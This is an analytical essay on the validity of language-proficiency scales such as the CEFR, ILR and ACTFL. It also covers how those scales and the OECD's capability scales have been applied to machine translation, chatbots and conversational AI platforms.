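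In *The shaky ground beneath the CEFR* (2007), the applied linguist Jan Hulstijn objects that a level mixes two dimensions of proficiency, the quantitative (roughly how many situations a person can deal with) and the qualitative (roughly how well she uses the language in them). These need not improve together. A market trader may bargain and joke all day in a second language with poor grammar, while a literature student who writes faultless sentences in it can't follow a telephone call. Rating both B1 would hide the difference.

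Hulstijn (2014), in *The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages*, argues that the six levels lack support from data on language use, and asks researchers to investigate mismatches between communicative and linguistic competence. He also argues that the framework's levels mix language proficiency with intellectual ability. If the top levels require a person to follow and construct complicated arguments, a native speaker with little schooling may never reach them. Hulstijn proposes testing which levels native speakers can reach. Berger's work on academic speaking is consistent with this concern, because argument and reasoning become prominent partway up his scale, and speakers improve in more than their general command of the language.

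North's emphasis on profiles partly addresses this, since an examiner can report range, accuracy and fluency separately. But a profile doesn't help when a single descriptor requires both good language and good reasoning. This is a particular problem for chatbots, which can write faultless sentences about a dispute they have misunderstood.

### Levels that are true by definition

Lantolf and Frawley had raised a related objection to the American scales much earlier, in 1985. As Fulcher reports, they argued that the claims behind ACTFL's levels were "true by definition only". According to ACTFL, for example, an Advanced speaker can handle a situation with a complication. An examiner might test a candidate by acting out a scene in which a hotel has lost her booking, and rate her Advanced if she copes. Because candidates are rated Advanced for coping with complications, no interview result could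 contradict the scale's claim that Advanced speakers can do so.

Fulcher makes the same criticism of the recordings that examination boards use to illustrate CEFR levels. He adds that when judges disagree about the level of a test, the organisers train them until they produce the required judgements.

The charge of circularity is only partly fair to the Swiss scale. The teachers' ratings could have contradicted the scale makers' expectations and sometimes did, as when descriptors written for B2 came out at B1, so the ranking of descriptors by difficulty is an empirical claim. But the scale makers defined B2 by its descriptors, so saying that B2 speakers can defend an opinion adds no information about any particular speaker. Showing that the levels describe real competence takes evidence from outside the test, for instance that people rated Advanced cope better when real hotels lose their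 bookings.

### Counting what learners do

Wisniewski tested whether descriptors fit learners' speech without relying on ratings for the comparison. She used recordings from an oral test of 98 pupils aged 17 and 18 who were learning Italian or German in South Tyrol, a largely bilingual part of Italy. Each pupil described a picture of a person and then discussed reality television or horoscopes with an interviewer. She selected 19 pupils who should have been easy cases for the scales, because they had produced enough clear speech and their ratings were highly reliable and similar across the criteria.

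Wisniewski turned the A2, B1 and B2 descriptions of fluency, vocabulary range and vocabulary control into features that two coders could count in the transcripts. For example, the A2 description of fluency mentions false starts, so the coders counted them. She then used cluster analysis to group pupils with similar counts and checked whether the groups matched what the level descriptions predict.

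Some features were too rare to be of much use. Pupils averaged 0.42 false starts in the picture task and 1.47 in the discussion. The B1 description depends on why the speaker pauses, but the coders could not find a reason for about 55 per cent of the pauses. Major errors made up 42 per cent of vocabulary errors in the picture task and only 33 per cent in the more demanding discussion, although the B1 description of vocabulary control implies that they become more common as the ideas become more complex.

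The table counts how many of the 19 pupils matched no level, one level or several in Wisniewski's results.

| Scale and task | No level | One level | Two or three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, picture | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Fluency, discussion | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Vocabulary range, picture | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Vocabulary range, discussion | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Vocabulary control, picture | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Vocabulary control, discussion | 3 | 7 | 9 |

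A pupil's speech matched exactly one level in only 47 of the 114 cases. One pupil's fluency matched B2 in the picture task and A2 in the discussion. In general, the task affected the results more than the language did.

Wisniewski also compared the counts with standard measures. Several fluency features correlated well with measures such as speech rate, but none of the vocabulary range features she could test correlated with breadth of vocabulary, which the range scale is supposed to describe. In some comparisons, pupils who matched the A2 description of vocabulary control did better on vocabulary measures than pupils in the higher groups, so that description may be at the wrong level.

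These are poor results for the scales, but some of them follow from the method. Every pupil met the A2 description of vocabulary range, so the cluster analysis could not use it to separate them. An examiner would have given A2 to anyone who met that description and nothing higher, including the pupils left with "no level" on this scale. On a cumulative scale, a pupil who matches B2 should also match A2 if the descriptions list abilities. Matching both is contradictory only if they list limitations, such as the pauses and false starts in the A2 fluency description.

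Wisniewski also had to leave out anything too subjective to quantify, including the B2 statement that regular interaction with native speakers is "quite possible". That statement is close to what seems to separate A2 from B2 best, which is how speakers share the work of conversation. The study covered only 19 pupils across two languages, and she warns against generalising from such small groups. After these caveats, the most worrying results are that the vocabulary range features had no link to breadth of vocabulary and that 11 of the 38 fluency performances matched no level.

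### Matching descriptors to filmed performances

Berger kept human judgement but tied it to performances. He examined two scales, one for academic presentations and one for discussions, which a group from four Austrian universities had written for levels C1 and C2. He split their descriptors into 174 short units. One long sentence about keeping up with a discussion, arguing a position and responding to questions became seven. Then 21 university teachers who had never seen the scales sorted the units into three levels. They agreed moderately, and Berger used a Rasch analysis of their answers to estimate each unit's difficulty.

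These estimates still reflected what teachers believed about speaking. Berger therefore filmed students of English in mock examinations, recording 75 presentations and 78 performances in role-play discussions. Eight teachers watched the films online and rated, on a five-point scale, how accurately each unit described the student. Berger arranged enough overlap to link all the ratings, so no teacher had to rate every film. This produced 21,909 usable ratings for a second Rasch analysis.

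Both analyses put the units in a sensible order that generally matched the authors' intentions, and the two sets of difficulty values correlated strongly. The two methods agreed less well about which level each unit belonged to. This can happen because a small difference in difficulty can move a unit across a cut-off. If the cut-off is at 1.0 logits, a unit with a value of 0.9 by one method and 1.1 by the other falls into two different levels. Berger concludes that the choice of validation method affects the resulting scale, and recommends using several methods together.

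He also found that the original scales were not ready for use, so he kept the best units, modified others and removed the problematic ones. Units about language generally worked better than units about the task. Units for presentations worked better than units for discussions, which is a little discouraging for anyone who wants to rate conversation. Units worded much like the CEFR were also more likely to work well, perhaps because the CEFR's wording is good or because the teachers already knew it.

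Judgements of filmed students are better evidence than judgements of sentences alone. However, Berger's raters were language teachers, like many of the people who write such scales. His students were all near the end of their degrees or at a similar stage, so the study tests the order over a narrow range of ability.

Berger's results are more favourable than Wisniewski's partly because he held descriptors to a different standard. Experienced teachers may apply "can argue a formal position convincingly" fairly consistently, even though nobody can count convincingness in a transcript. A descriptor can therefore summarise a performance fairly without listing observable features, but its meaning then depends heavily on the people who apply it.

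### How examinations are linked to levels

Most people encounter the CEFR levels on a test certificate, so test developers have to link scores to the descriptors. *Still Deluded by Artifices?* (Papageorgiou, 2022) outlines the procedure in the Council of Europe's 2009 manual. Developers first check whether the test's content covers the abilities that the CEFR describes. They then set a minimum score for each level, usually by asking a panel of experts how someone who only just reaches that level would do on the test. Finally, they look for supporting evidence, such as teachers' ratings, self-assessments or scores on other tests.

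Papageorgiou, who works for ETS, the producer of the TOEFL test of English, reassesses Fulcher's criticism and offers a qualified defence of linking. He thinks a familiar level can make a score easier to interpret, and points out that Fulcher also accepts that "can do" statements are useful for this. But Papageorgiou thinks people often read too much into the link. Some treat it as proof that the test is sound, although the manual calls linking a poor test "a wasted enterprise". Others assume that tests linked to the same level have the same content or difficulty, but a B1 on a test for children does not mean the same as a B1 on a test for professional purposes. He suggests that test developers also publish descriptors for their own test, based on how its candidates perform.

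Test providers also interpret the levels differently. In 2010, ETS compared TOEFL scores with those on IELTS, another major English test, and found that an IELTS score of 6 corresponded to a TOEFL score of 60 to 78. The research linking IELTS to the CEFR places a 6 at B2, while TOEFL's own range for B2 is 72 to 94. A student who would score 65 on TOEFL would therefore probably be rated B2 on IELTS but below B2 on TOEFL. Papageorgiou also quotes the researcher Anthony Green, who wrote that one agency's B2 "may be another's A2/B1". These differences are hard to reconcile with North's claim, reported by Deygers and colleagues, that professionals in the main European testing associations interpret the levels uniformly.

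The two main Dutch-language tests for entry to Flemish universities are both formally linked to B2, but they differ in format and scoring, as Deygers et al. explain in a separate article. One includes an automatically scored computer test and has no written production tasks, while trained raters mark the other for content and form. *The B2 level and the dream of a common standard* (Deygers, Van Gorp and Demeester, 2018) compares the results of 82 candidates who took both tests within a week. The overall scores correlated highly, but the oral scores correlated less well, even though the oral parts are very similar and both use criteria based on the CEFR. A high correlation does not make the tests interchangeable, because it shows only that they rank candidates similarly, and one could still be much harder to pass.

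Evidence that B2 is the right level for a given decision is scarcer still. Deygers and colleagues interviewed 30 language-testing professionals about university entrance in 28 European countries and regions. B2 was the only required level in nine of these places and one of several in another ten. Only one respondent claimed that the local requirement had an empirical basis. Another recalled that a university adopted B2 after the respondent told it that most of Europe used that level. Asked whether B2 was enough to start a degree, 10 respondents said yes (7 of them only as an absolute minimum), 15 said no or not quite, and 5 didn't know. There is also little research on how students cope in the months after they pass, according to *University entrance language tests* (2017).

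Gautschi (2015), in *The CEFR, language norms and testing*, traces part of the problem to the Swiss project's reliance on teachers as its only informants. He thinks the evidence supports uses within education, such as placing a pupil in a suitable class, but not yet decisions by employers or immigration authorities, who need to know how people will manage outside the classroom. He suggests studying how the people who will talk to the test takers judge their proficiency.

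### Which objections defeat the scale

None of these objections overturns the general order of the descriptors. The order held with a new group of teachers in Jones and Harding's study, and Berger found that his own scales were similarly stable when he moved from sorted sentences to filmed students. Fulcher is right that the CEFR's order reflects teachers' perceptions of difficulty, but those perceptions are reasonable evidence about pupils they know. The circularity objection is a reason to look for evidence outside the test, and it would be decisive only if nobody could find any.

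Wisniewski's results could be a more serious problem, but her sample is too small to settle the matter. If a larger study, with tasks designed to bring out rare words, again found no link between the vocabulary range descriptors and the breadth of learners' vocabulary, the vocabulary range scale would need rewriting.

Given these objections, it is a mistake to treat a single overall level as a full account of someone's competence, or to assume that any B2 certificate will do for any purpose. An institution can partly avoid both mistakes by asking for a profile from a named test, but it still has to find out what its own students or employees need.

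The CEFR's lack of a theory is a bigger problem when evaluators apply its levels to machines. The framework gives them no basis for predicting which tasks a chatbot will do well or badly, so they have to work out the order of difficulty again from the chatbot's own performances.

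## Language-proficiency scales applied to machines

US government agencies were trying to place machine translation on the ILR scale long before chatbots were good enough to rate. Officials already knew roughly what a linguist at level 2 could do and wanted software described in the same terms. Researchers have since applied proficiency scales to machines in three ways, and "level 3" means something different in each. Some give the machine, or a person relying on it, a test written for people. Others keep only the layout of a human scale, with its ordered levels and separate skills, and replace the contents. Still others assign levels from a checklist.

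### A learner's exam for translation software

Reeder (2006), in *Direct Application of A Language Learner Test To MT Evaluation*, tested three French-to-English translation systems with the kind of exam that a government language school gives its students. She took five texts from a course that follows the ILR scale, one for each level from 0 to 4, and asked judges to mark the translations by the rules of a professional qualifying exam. Judges deducted four points for a serious grammatical error, two for a wrong or untranslated word, one for an awkward phrase, and half a point for a minor slip.

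Reeder subtracted these points from the text's word count and divided the result by the word count, so a flawless translation scored 1. A 150-word text with ten untranslated words and four awkward phrases would score (150 − 24) / 150, or 0.84, and fail, because a pass required more than 0.90.

| Level of text | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
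| 2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

No system passed at any level. Surprisingly, all three did best on level 2, which uses factual news reports, and worst on level 0, which uses single words and short phrases such as newspaper headings. About three quarters of the errors at level 0 were wrong or missing words. Headings contain few of the common function words that any system can translate, and developers had mostly built their systems for news and technical writing.

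Examiners expect a student who passes at level 2 to pass at levels 0 and 1 as well. Reeder concludes that this assumption does not hold for machine translation, so at least one kind of machine seems not to follow the cumulative order that human scales rely on. Her evidence is thin, though. She had one short text per level, and she discarded the marks of one of her four judges, who was lenient and stopped marking early. The level 1 sample she prints misspells the French verb in "what's your name?", a mistake that a learner would probably have read past, but two of the systems left the word in French.

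More recent systems may behave differently. *ComplexityMT* (2026) tested four language models and a commercial translation system on texts in six languages, and found that texts at higher CEFR levels are harder to translate, as one would expect from human learners. This suggests that the reversal in Reeder's experiment may have been specific to older technology, although the two studies used different scales and texts.

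*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) applies proficiency levels to texts, not to translation systems. It includes a prompt for a model judge to rate how proficient a person would have to be to translate a given text, on a scale from 0 to 120 with 20 points for each CEFR level. The even spacing is for convenience, since the levels are not equally wide on the Swiss scale. Even if the judge's rating is right, translating a C1 text well does not show that a system can do the other things a C1 speaker can do.

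### Testing the person who reads the translation

A translation can contain many errors and still tell readers what they need to know. *Machine Translation for Government Applications* (Jones, Shen and Herzog, 2009) describes a way to measure whether it does. In 2003 Ray Clifford, chancellor of the Defense Language Institute, which trains US military linguists, suggested that tests for language learners could also measure the quality of machine translation. The institute's Defense Language Proficiency Test was too expensive and too important to expose to extra use, so the researchers built a variant on the same principles.

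In this variant, English speakers read translations of foreign texts and answer questions about them. Each text has a professional and a machine translation, and the gap between readers' scores on the two shows how much the machine translation lost. In an earlier, less demanding pilot, *The Effect of Text Difficulty on Machine Translation Performance* (Clifford, Granoien and colleagues, 2004) compared automatic quality scores with the ILR levels of texts in five languages.

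Jones, Herzog and colleagues (2007), in *ILR-Based MT Comprehension Test with Multi-Level Questions*, had 49 people read English translations of 24 Arabic documents taken from newswire, newsgroups, broadcast news and talk radio. Each person read each document in either a professional translation or a machine translation, assigned at random. Two testing experts wrote and marked the questions without seeing the machine translations. Readers answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly from the professional translations and 74 per cent from the machine translations, which also took them about 15 per cent longer to read.

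The table compares these results with those of the first test in 2004, as percentages of correct answers. The two tests used different materials, so small changes in the scores mean little.

| Level of question | Professional, 2004 | Machine, 2004 | Professional, 2006 | Machine, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 75 | 97 | 77 |
| 2 | 91 | 76 | 96 | 82 |
| 2+ | – | – | 91 | 76 |
| 3 | 79 | 51 | 88 | 51 |

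At the 70 per cent pass mark often used in such tests, readers of machine translations passed at every level except 3, where questions concern hypotheses, opinions and implications. Level 1 results were again weaker than the researchers expected. But the 2006 test had no true level 1 documents, and its level 1 questions asked about simple elements, such as names, in harder documents. Readers did worse on questions about personal names (71 per cent correct) than on other questions (83 per cent). The result is therefore stronger evidence that the systems handled names poorly than that they failed on simple texts.

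The number of errors in a translation explained only about a third of the variation in comprehension. One passage about foot massage was badly garbled, but every reader could tell that one should start with oil. Another passage had far fewer errors, but nobody could answer the question about it because the machine had left out the name they needed. In a report on the attack on the warship USS Cole, the machine garbled a negative, and every reader wrongly concluded that there had been a warning.

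Readers used their knowledge of English and of the world to work out the garbled passages, so the level describes a reader and a machine together. *Using United States government language proficiency standards for MT evaluation* (2011) states its aim as finding the level of comprehension that an English reader can reach with machine translation. This is sensible for an army to measure if it plans to give soldiers the software, but it would be a mistake to quote the same level for a system that has to act on the foreign text without a reader.

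The levels also transferred poorly to conversation. In a 2007 experiment for the US Army, soldiers used machine translations of spoken interviews to fill in a form with each person's name, address and languages. They got about 30 per cent right. In one sample, a man asked for his name appears to reply "milk a mechanic and I am here". Soldiers did much better when the system worked from error-free transcripts, so speech recognition caused much of the trouble. The developers had also not designed the system for such interviews. In 2009, Jones and colleagues thought that interactive translation would need its own exam, adapted from the oral interview that government agencies use, and guessed that level 1 would suit it best.

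### Chatbots that write at a requested level

People who practise a language with a chatbot usually want it to talk at about their own level. In *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots*, Glandorf, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to match the learner's level by controlling the chatbot's grammar. They used the English Grammar Profile, a catalogue of 1,222 grammar skills that its makers drew from learners' writing and assigned to CEFR levels. At A2, for instance, a learner can follow a superlative with "in" and a place, as in "the biggest room in the house".

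Glandorf and colleagues tested ways to make a chatbot continue an everyday conversation while using particular grammatical forms, or forms at a particular proficiency level. They compared ordinary prompting, further training, and a method that adjusts the model's choice of each next word, using small classifiers that predict whether the finished sentence will contain the requested form. With this last method, Llama 3, an open model from Meta, included 59.3 per cent of the requested forms and wrote as correctly as OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

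That figure covers a small part of grammar. The researchers trained automatic detectors for 53 skills involving superlatives, negation and "would", but only 28 were precise enough to use, none of them for a C2 skill. The classifiers that steered the model had the same design as the detectors that scored it, which may have inflated the result. But both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The study also used simulated learners. For 25 of 47 pairs of forms, the simulation predicted that hearing one form would make a learner significantly more likely to use the other.

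Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2025), in *Towards Ontology-Based Descriptions of Conversations with Qualitatively-Defined Concepts*, replaced the CEFR's descriptions with features that a program can measure, such as word length, subordinate clauses and readability scores. A simple classifier using these features gave news texts the same level as human experts did 66 per cent of the time, and most of its mistakes were off by one level. The paper calls this promising because human annotators agreed with one another only 41 per cent of the time. But those annotators labelled single sentences from a different collection, so the two figures are not really comparable.

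The same team then found that, before further training, Llama 3's output had much the same reading difficulty at every CEFR level. Training on labelled examples separated simple sentences from the rest, at least on a standard readability formula. This is some evidence that models can learn to adjust the difficulty of their wording. Staying at B1 through a long conversation with a confused learner is harder, and a readability formula can't measure it.

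### Why B1 text is not B1 competence

Gendron and colleagues define a B1 utterance as one that a user at exactly level B1 can phrase. This is a reasonable way to label text, but a B1 utterance doesn't show that its speaker is at B1. A C2 speaker can also say "I'm going to the shop because we need milk", and the same sentence could appear in a phrase book.

A chatbot asked for B1 English is working below its ability, unlike a learner at B1, who is doing about the best she can. Producing B1 English on request is therefore little evidence of the chatbot's upper limit. Failure does not show that it is below B1 either, since a chatbot that drifts into C1 vocabulary has failed to follow the instruction without showing any lack of B1 ability.

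Text features also don't capture most of what the level describes. At B1, a learner can return an unsatisfactory purchase and complain about it. A chatbot playing the customer might use short, correct sentences of the right difficulty and still complain about the wrong item or forget what the shop assistant has offered. A grammar detector or a readability formula would not detect these errors. To show that the chatbot meets the descriptor, someone has to give it the task, preferably with a partner who sometimes misunderstands.

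Adjusting to a weaker partner is a useful ability that good language teachers have and many fluent speakers lack. In CEFR terms, it is probably closer to mediation than to the learner's own level. A chatbot's maker could fairly cite this ability as evidence that the chatbot suits beginners, but not that it has a B1 level itself.

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the ILR descriptions to compare answers in six languages from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The descriptions provide terms for describing differences in complexity, register and appropriateness, which is useful if a model writes more stiffly in one language than in another. However, they were written about people, and an answer that reads like level 3 writing is only one sample of what the model produces.

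### A scale built from platform features

*A Maturity Assessment Framework for Conversational AI Development Platforms* (Aronsson, Lu et al., 2021) borrows only the structure of the CEFR, ACTFL and ILR scales for human language proficiency. It keeps their ordered levels and separate skills but gives them new contents. Its scale rates development platforms, the toolkits companies use to build chatbots, such as Google's DialogFlow and Amazon Lex. Aronsson, Lu and colleagues found no existing definition of conversational maturity, so they defined it as a system's ability "to participate in a human-like conversation".

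The researchers chose twelve platforms after a literature search, advice from a company and a web search. In the summer of 2019, they read the platforms' documentation and listed 54 features. They grouped the features they judged to contribute to maturity into four levels, each with two halves. Many of the features concern intents and entities. An intent is what the user wants to achieve, such as learning the weather, and an entity is a key piece of information for answering, such as the city. The table summarizes the two skills at each level.

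| Level | Understanding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Simple one-off questions and greetings | Single words and numbers |
| 1b | Predefined questions, and simple ones from related domains | Short phrases |
| 2a | Longer queries | Full sentences; asks the user to confirm or repeat |
| 2b | Context during a short conversation | Asks for missing information and follows up |
| 3a | Context during a whole conversation, misspellings, small talk | Small talk |
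| 3b | Several intents in one query | An answer to each |
| 4a | Changes of topic; at least two languages | Different languages, translation, some sentiment |
| 4b | The user's feelings, including from speech | Expresses feelings |

To reach a level, a platform must have that level's features and those of every level below. DialogFlow and Amazon Lex ranked highest, at 3b. Microsoft's, IBM's and VoiceXML's platforms were at 3a, Rasa's at 2b and a platform called TDM at 2a. The other five were at 1b.

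Requiring a platform to have every lower feature produces some odd results. Rasa's platform stopped at 2b because it lacked spelling correction, no matter how well it might have handled the higher levels. IBM's and VoiceXML's stopped at 3a because they did not separate language-specific information from the rest. According to the paper, that separation makes translation and maintenance easier, which matters to developers but might never be noticed by users. Taken strictly, level 4b also requires a platform to detect when someone is speaking, so a text-only platform could never reach the top.

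Unlike the Swiss team, Aronsson and colleagues had no data on difficulty and placed the features by judgement. Nobody rated conversations with chatbots built on the platforms, so there is no evidence that a 3b platform produces better conversations than a 2a one. A careless developer could also build a poor chatbot on an excellent platform.

The paper acknowledges several of these limits. The scale records only whether a platform has a feature, not how well the feature works. Documentation can be incomplete or oversell the product, and the researchers concede that their choice of features and levels could be considered subjective. They suggest addressing this with a large user-rating study. For the master's thesis behind the paper, *A Maturity Assessment Framework for Conversational AI Development Platforms*, Aronsson and Lu (2019) worked with Talkamatic, the company that makes TDM. TDM's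 middling rating of 2a gives no sign that this helped the company. The scale is still a useful inventory of what platforms offered in 2019, and a developer could use it to see what a product lacked.

### Checklists and an oral exam

*Recommended Practice for The Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue System Capabilities* (IEEE 3128-2025), from the engineering association IEEE, covers finished chatbots, consulting terminals and operation interfaces. According to its scope statement, it defines types and levels of capability, and its checklist tables give the criteria for each level. The assessor applies these criteria to the system's behaviour and performance, which are better evidence than the maker's documentation. IEEE also wants industry and researchers to agree on terms and test methods, and offers the practice as a test guide for smart manufacturing and smart cities.

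Checklists can make it easier for two assessors to reach the same result, but they don't by themselves show that the criteria for a higher level are harder to meet, or that a system that meets them in a test will work well outside it. Industry schemes can be much looser. In 2020 Rasa, a company that makes chatbot software, described five levels, from web forms and command lines, through basic chatbots and assistants that follow context, to assistants that work out what users need and how much detail they want.

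*An Oral Exam for Measuring a Dialog System's Capabilities* (Cohen and Lane, 2016), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, proposes an assessment without levels. Cohen and Lane suggest that researchers first write an explicit model of the capabilities they care about. Their example has 13 capabilities in four categories: knowledge of objects, searching for objects, knowledge of actions, and simple planning. One capability is answering yes-or-no questions about an object's type, such as whether a car is a vehicle.

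A human examiner receives a capability and a concept, such as "coffee shop", and makes up a question to elicit the desired behaviour. She may rephrase the question or ask for clarification before marking a pass or a fail, which makes it harder for a chatbot to pass by being evasive. When an examiner asked one system whether moons have gravity, it replied "Duh". She insisted on a yes or no, and the system failed after evading the question again.

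Six examiners tested Google Now (a voice assistant), Cleverbot (a chatbot) and a graduate student in a total of 468 trials. Cohen and Lane averaged the results within each of four categories and added the averages, for a maximum score of 4. The student scored 3.63, Google Now 1.04 and Cleverbot 0.31. Google Now was as good as the student at giving definitions but much worse at other questions that draw on the same knowledge. In one exchange, it could give the distance to the moon but could not say whether the moon is a thing. A scale on which having a harder ability implies having the easier ones would badly misdescribe such a system.

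Cohen and Lane also measure breadth, or how evenly a system's success is spread over the categories:

B = −(1 / ln n) × Σ q ln q

Here n is the number of categories and q is the share of the system's total score that comes from each one. The breadth B is 0 if all the success is in one category and 1 if it is spread evenly. B doesn't measure how much success there is, so it means little without the total score. For example, a system that passes 10 per cent of the trials in every category has a B of 1, the same as a person who passes them all.

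The exam took about half an hour per examiner and system, but the scores varied too much to establish a difference in breadth between the two programs, even when pooled from three examiners. The results also depend heavily on the chosen concepts, which were only five objects and four actions. Still, the exam gives developers a profile they can act on, and it doesn't assume which capabilities should come first.

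### What language models did to feature-based levels

On the older platforms, a developer listed the intents a chatbot should recognise and the pieces of information, or slots, it had to collect for each. To book a flight, it might need a destination, a date and a time. A user who wrote "Book me a flight to Tokyo, and will it rain there?" expressed two intents in one message, and a chatbot could deal with both only if the platform supported this. Platform support for multiple intents was therefore reasonable evidence that a chatbot could handle such messages.

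A language model works from the text of the conversation and doesn't need such a list. A general-purpose chatbot built on one can usually answer both questions, understand misspellings, make small talk, change topic and switch languages. These abilities cover most of levels 3 and 4a on the scale by Aronsson and colleagues. Under a strict reading of the scale, however, the same chatbot fails level 1a because no developer has defined intents or entities for it.

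Rasa had already argued in 2020 that getting past its second level would mean "getting rid of intents". On the scale of Aronsson and colleagues, a system must handle intents in a more elaborate way to reach 3b, so the same engineering counts as progress on their scale and as an obstacle on Rasa's. A bank may still want fixed intents and slots for money transfers because they limit what the software can do. In that case they are evidence of control, but little evidence of how well the system converses.

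Descriptions of behaviour should stay useful for longer than descriptions of mechanisms. At Rasa's higher levels the user has less work to do, much like someone talking with a B2 speaker, and that idea applies however the software is built. But it needs conditions and tests before it can be used to rate a system. "Remembers context" hardly separates current chatbots, while "keeps using the corrected telephone number after twenty further turns" might. The OECD's language scale for AI defines its levels by comparison with people, which also avoids tying them to particular software.

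## Levels defined by comparison with people

In June 2025 the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests, released nine scales for rating AI. They cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. The OECD also drafted a tenth, for consciousness, but left it out. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for full human equivalence.

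Human abilities change slowly, so a scale built on them should outlast any particular kind of software. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says the levels should stay informative until AI surpasses the whole human range. Policy makers also know roughly what people can do, but few can interpret a benchmark score. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* cites OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and asks whether that makes AI ready for use throughout the economy.

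The same chatbot can look strong or weak depending on which people it is compared with. Some of the OECD's scales compare AI with average human performance and others with expert performance, an inconsistency the OECD plans to resolve. Other researchers have used skilled adults or a well-educated adult as the standard.

### How the OECD made the scales

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years. Each ability had its own authors, and the OECD credits three people with the language scale, fourteen with social interaction and two with problem solving. These authors chose the dimensions that matter for their ability, reviewed the available tests and example systems, and described five levels. Adjacent levels had to differ in kind, not just in how well a system performs, much as the Swiss team wanted the description of each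 CEFR level to include something new.

Twenty-five researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed drafts of the nine scales in late 2024. Some judged whether the scales covered enough, while others assessed a single scale in their own field. The OECD then revised the scales and published them as a beta version.

The OECD ordered its levels using the history of AI and what experts expect to be hard, whereas the Swiss team estimated the difficulty of each descriptor from ratings. History is decent evidence for the order of the lower levels, since programs could match keywords long before they could reliably interpret what a text meant. The order of the upper levels is a forecast because there is no history for them yet.

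### The language scale

The language scale combines six dimensions: meaning and style, modes of communication (such as text and speech), range of languages, knowledge, reasoning, and learning. This table condenses the OECD descriptors.

| Level | Meaning and style | Knowledge and reasoning | Modes and languages | Learning | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords | None | Text in one language | Only rules that people write | Keyword web search |
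| 2 | Grammatical sentences | A single collection of texts; basic problem solving | Two modes; the best-resourced languages | Retraining, perhaps with a new architecture | Parsing sentences |
| 3 | Reliably correct meaning | Several collections; some logic and social reasoning | Most modes; a variety of languages | Fine-tuning | Essay scoring, text classification |
| 4 | Appropriate to the context | Web-scale knowledge of complex subjects | All modes; some low-resource languages | Continuous, without major redesign | Dialogue |
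| 5 | Nuances of style, tone and humour | Real-time knowledge; critical thinking | Any language, learned from little data | Lifelong | Describing video, structured reasoning |

For conversation, the important step is from level 3 to level 4, where a system begins to interpret what people say in context. Dialogue is listed as a typical task only at level 4, yet the OECD placed the 2024 version of ChatGPT, a product built for dialogue, at roughly level 3. The experts matched tasks to levels only approximately, and they presumably had a harder kind of dialogue in mind than ChatGPT's usual exchanges, but the descriptor doesn't include the conditions that would make this clear. A company that wants a chatbot to settle billing disputes therefore can't tell whether level 4 covers a customer who changes her request halfway through.

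The learning column partly describes how the software works, so the problem with platform features still applies to some extent. A system that conversed superbly for years but learned nothing after its release would, strictly, fall short of level 5.

Level 5 also exceeds human ability, since no person can pick up any language on the fly from a small sample. A machine could match an accomplished human speaker in every conversation and still fail this descriptor, so the top of the scale is a poor marker of when AI equals people.

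The evidence for language is comparatively good. Researchers have built thousands of tests, which the field divides into roughly 40 types of task. The reviewers sampled half of these types, with at least one major benchmark for each. They still had to decide which level each benchmark corresponded to, and that level can change when test makers make the benchmark harder.

### The social interaction scale

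Three of this scale's seven dimensions describe the social setting: whether the system has a body, what it remembers about people, and whether it has a distinct identity. The other four are skills in communicating, dealing with emotion, perceiving social cues and solving social problems.

At level 1, a system can detect that someone is present and give a scripted reply. A level 2 system remembers some events, picks up emotion from tone and context, and applies past experience to recurring problems, but it cannot yet handle groups. At level 3, it reads body language, infers what people intend, and keeps a consistent personality that can develop. An example of a level 3 task is coordinating whose turn it is at a road intersection.

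At level 4, the system understands motives and copes with ambiguity. It can catch a waiter's eye, notice that a student has stopped paying attention, or decide when to interrupt a group. At level 5, it also behaves seamlessly in any social environment. For example, it can learn unfamiliar norms or describe a scene from someone else's point of view. Level 5 also requires unlimited social memory, which no human has.

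The level 4 examples are among the most useful descriptors in the set because an evaluator could stage them. Knowing when to interrupt matters a great deal in a voice assistant, and evaluators could test it without a robot.

The OECD put both GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2, for nearly opposite reasons. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited perception of social cues. AIBO has a body, a basic identity and basic perception, but it is worse at solving social problems. Someone choosing a companion for an elderly relative would learn very little from their shared level.

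Including the body makes sense for a scale that has to cover robots, and most human social life involves bodies. But embodiment is largely irrelevant to a telephone helpline. Human operators calm angry callers without visible gestures, yet a chatbot doing the same work would score lower on the scale for lacking them. An evaluator of conversational AI would do better to report the seven dimensions separately and leave embodiment out.

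### How a system gets its level

The OECD rates AI on each ability at the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably, but gives two versions of what this requires. In the method chapter, AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, although a particular system may lack some. In *Overview of current AI capabilities*, a system needs only most of the aspects described.

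The choice between the "most" rule and the "all" rule decided the best-known rating. The experts thought that the language models of 2024 were on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language. The models had most of what level 3 describes, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn as they went along. This is level 3 under the "most" rule, but it would be level 2 under the "all" rule because no other kind of system supplied the missing parts.

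The published ratings also describe the best AI systems in the whole field, so the levels for different abilities can be based on different systems. The table shows the ratings as of November 2024, when the OECD finalised them. The last column gives the OECD's separate judgements of language models, where it made any.

| Ability | Best of the field, 2024 | Systems behind the rating | Language models, 2024 |
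|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models, social robots | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planners and checkers | 1 |
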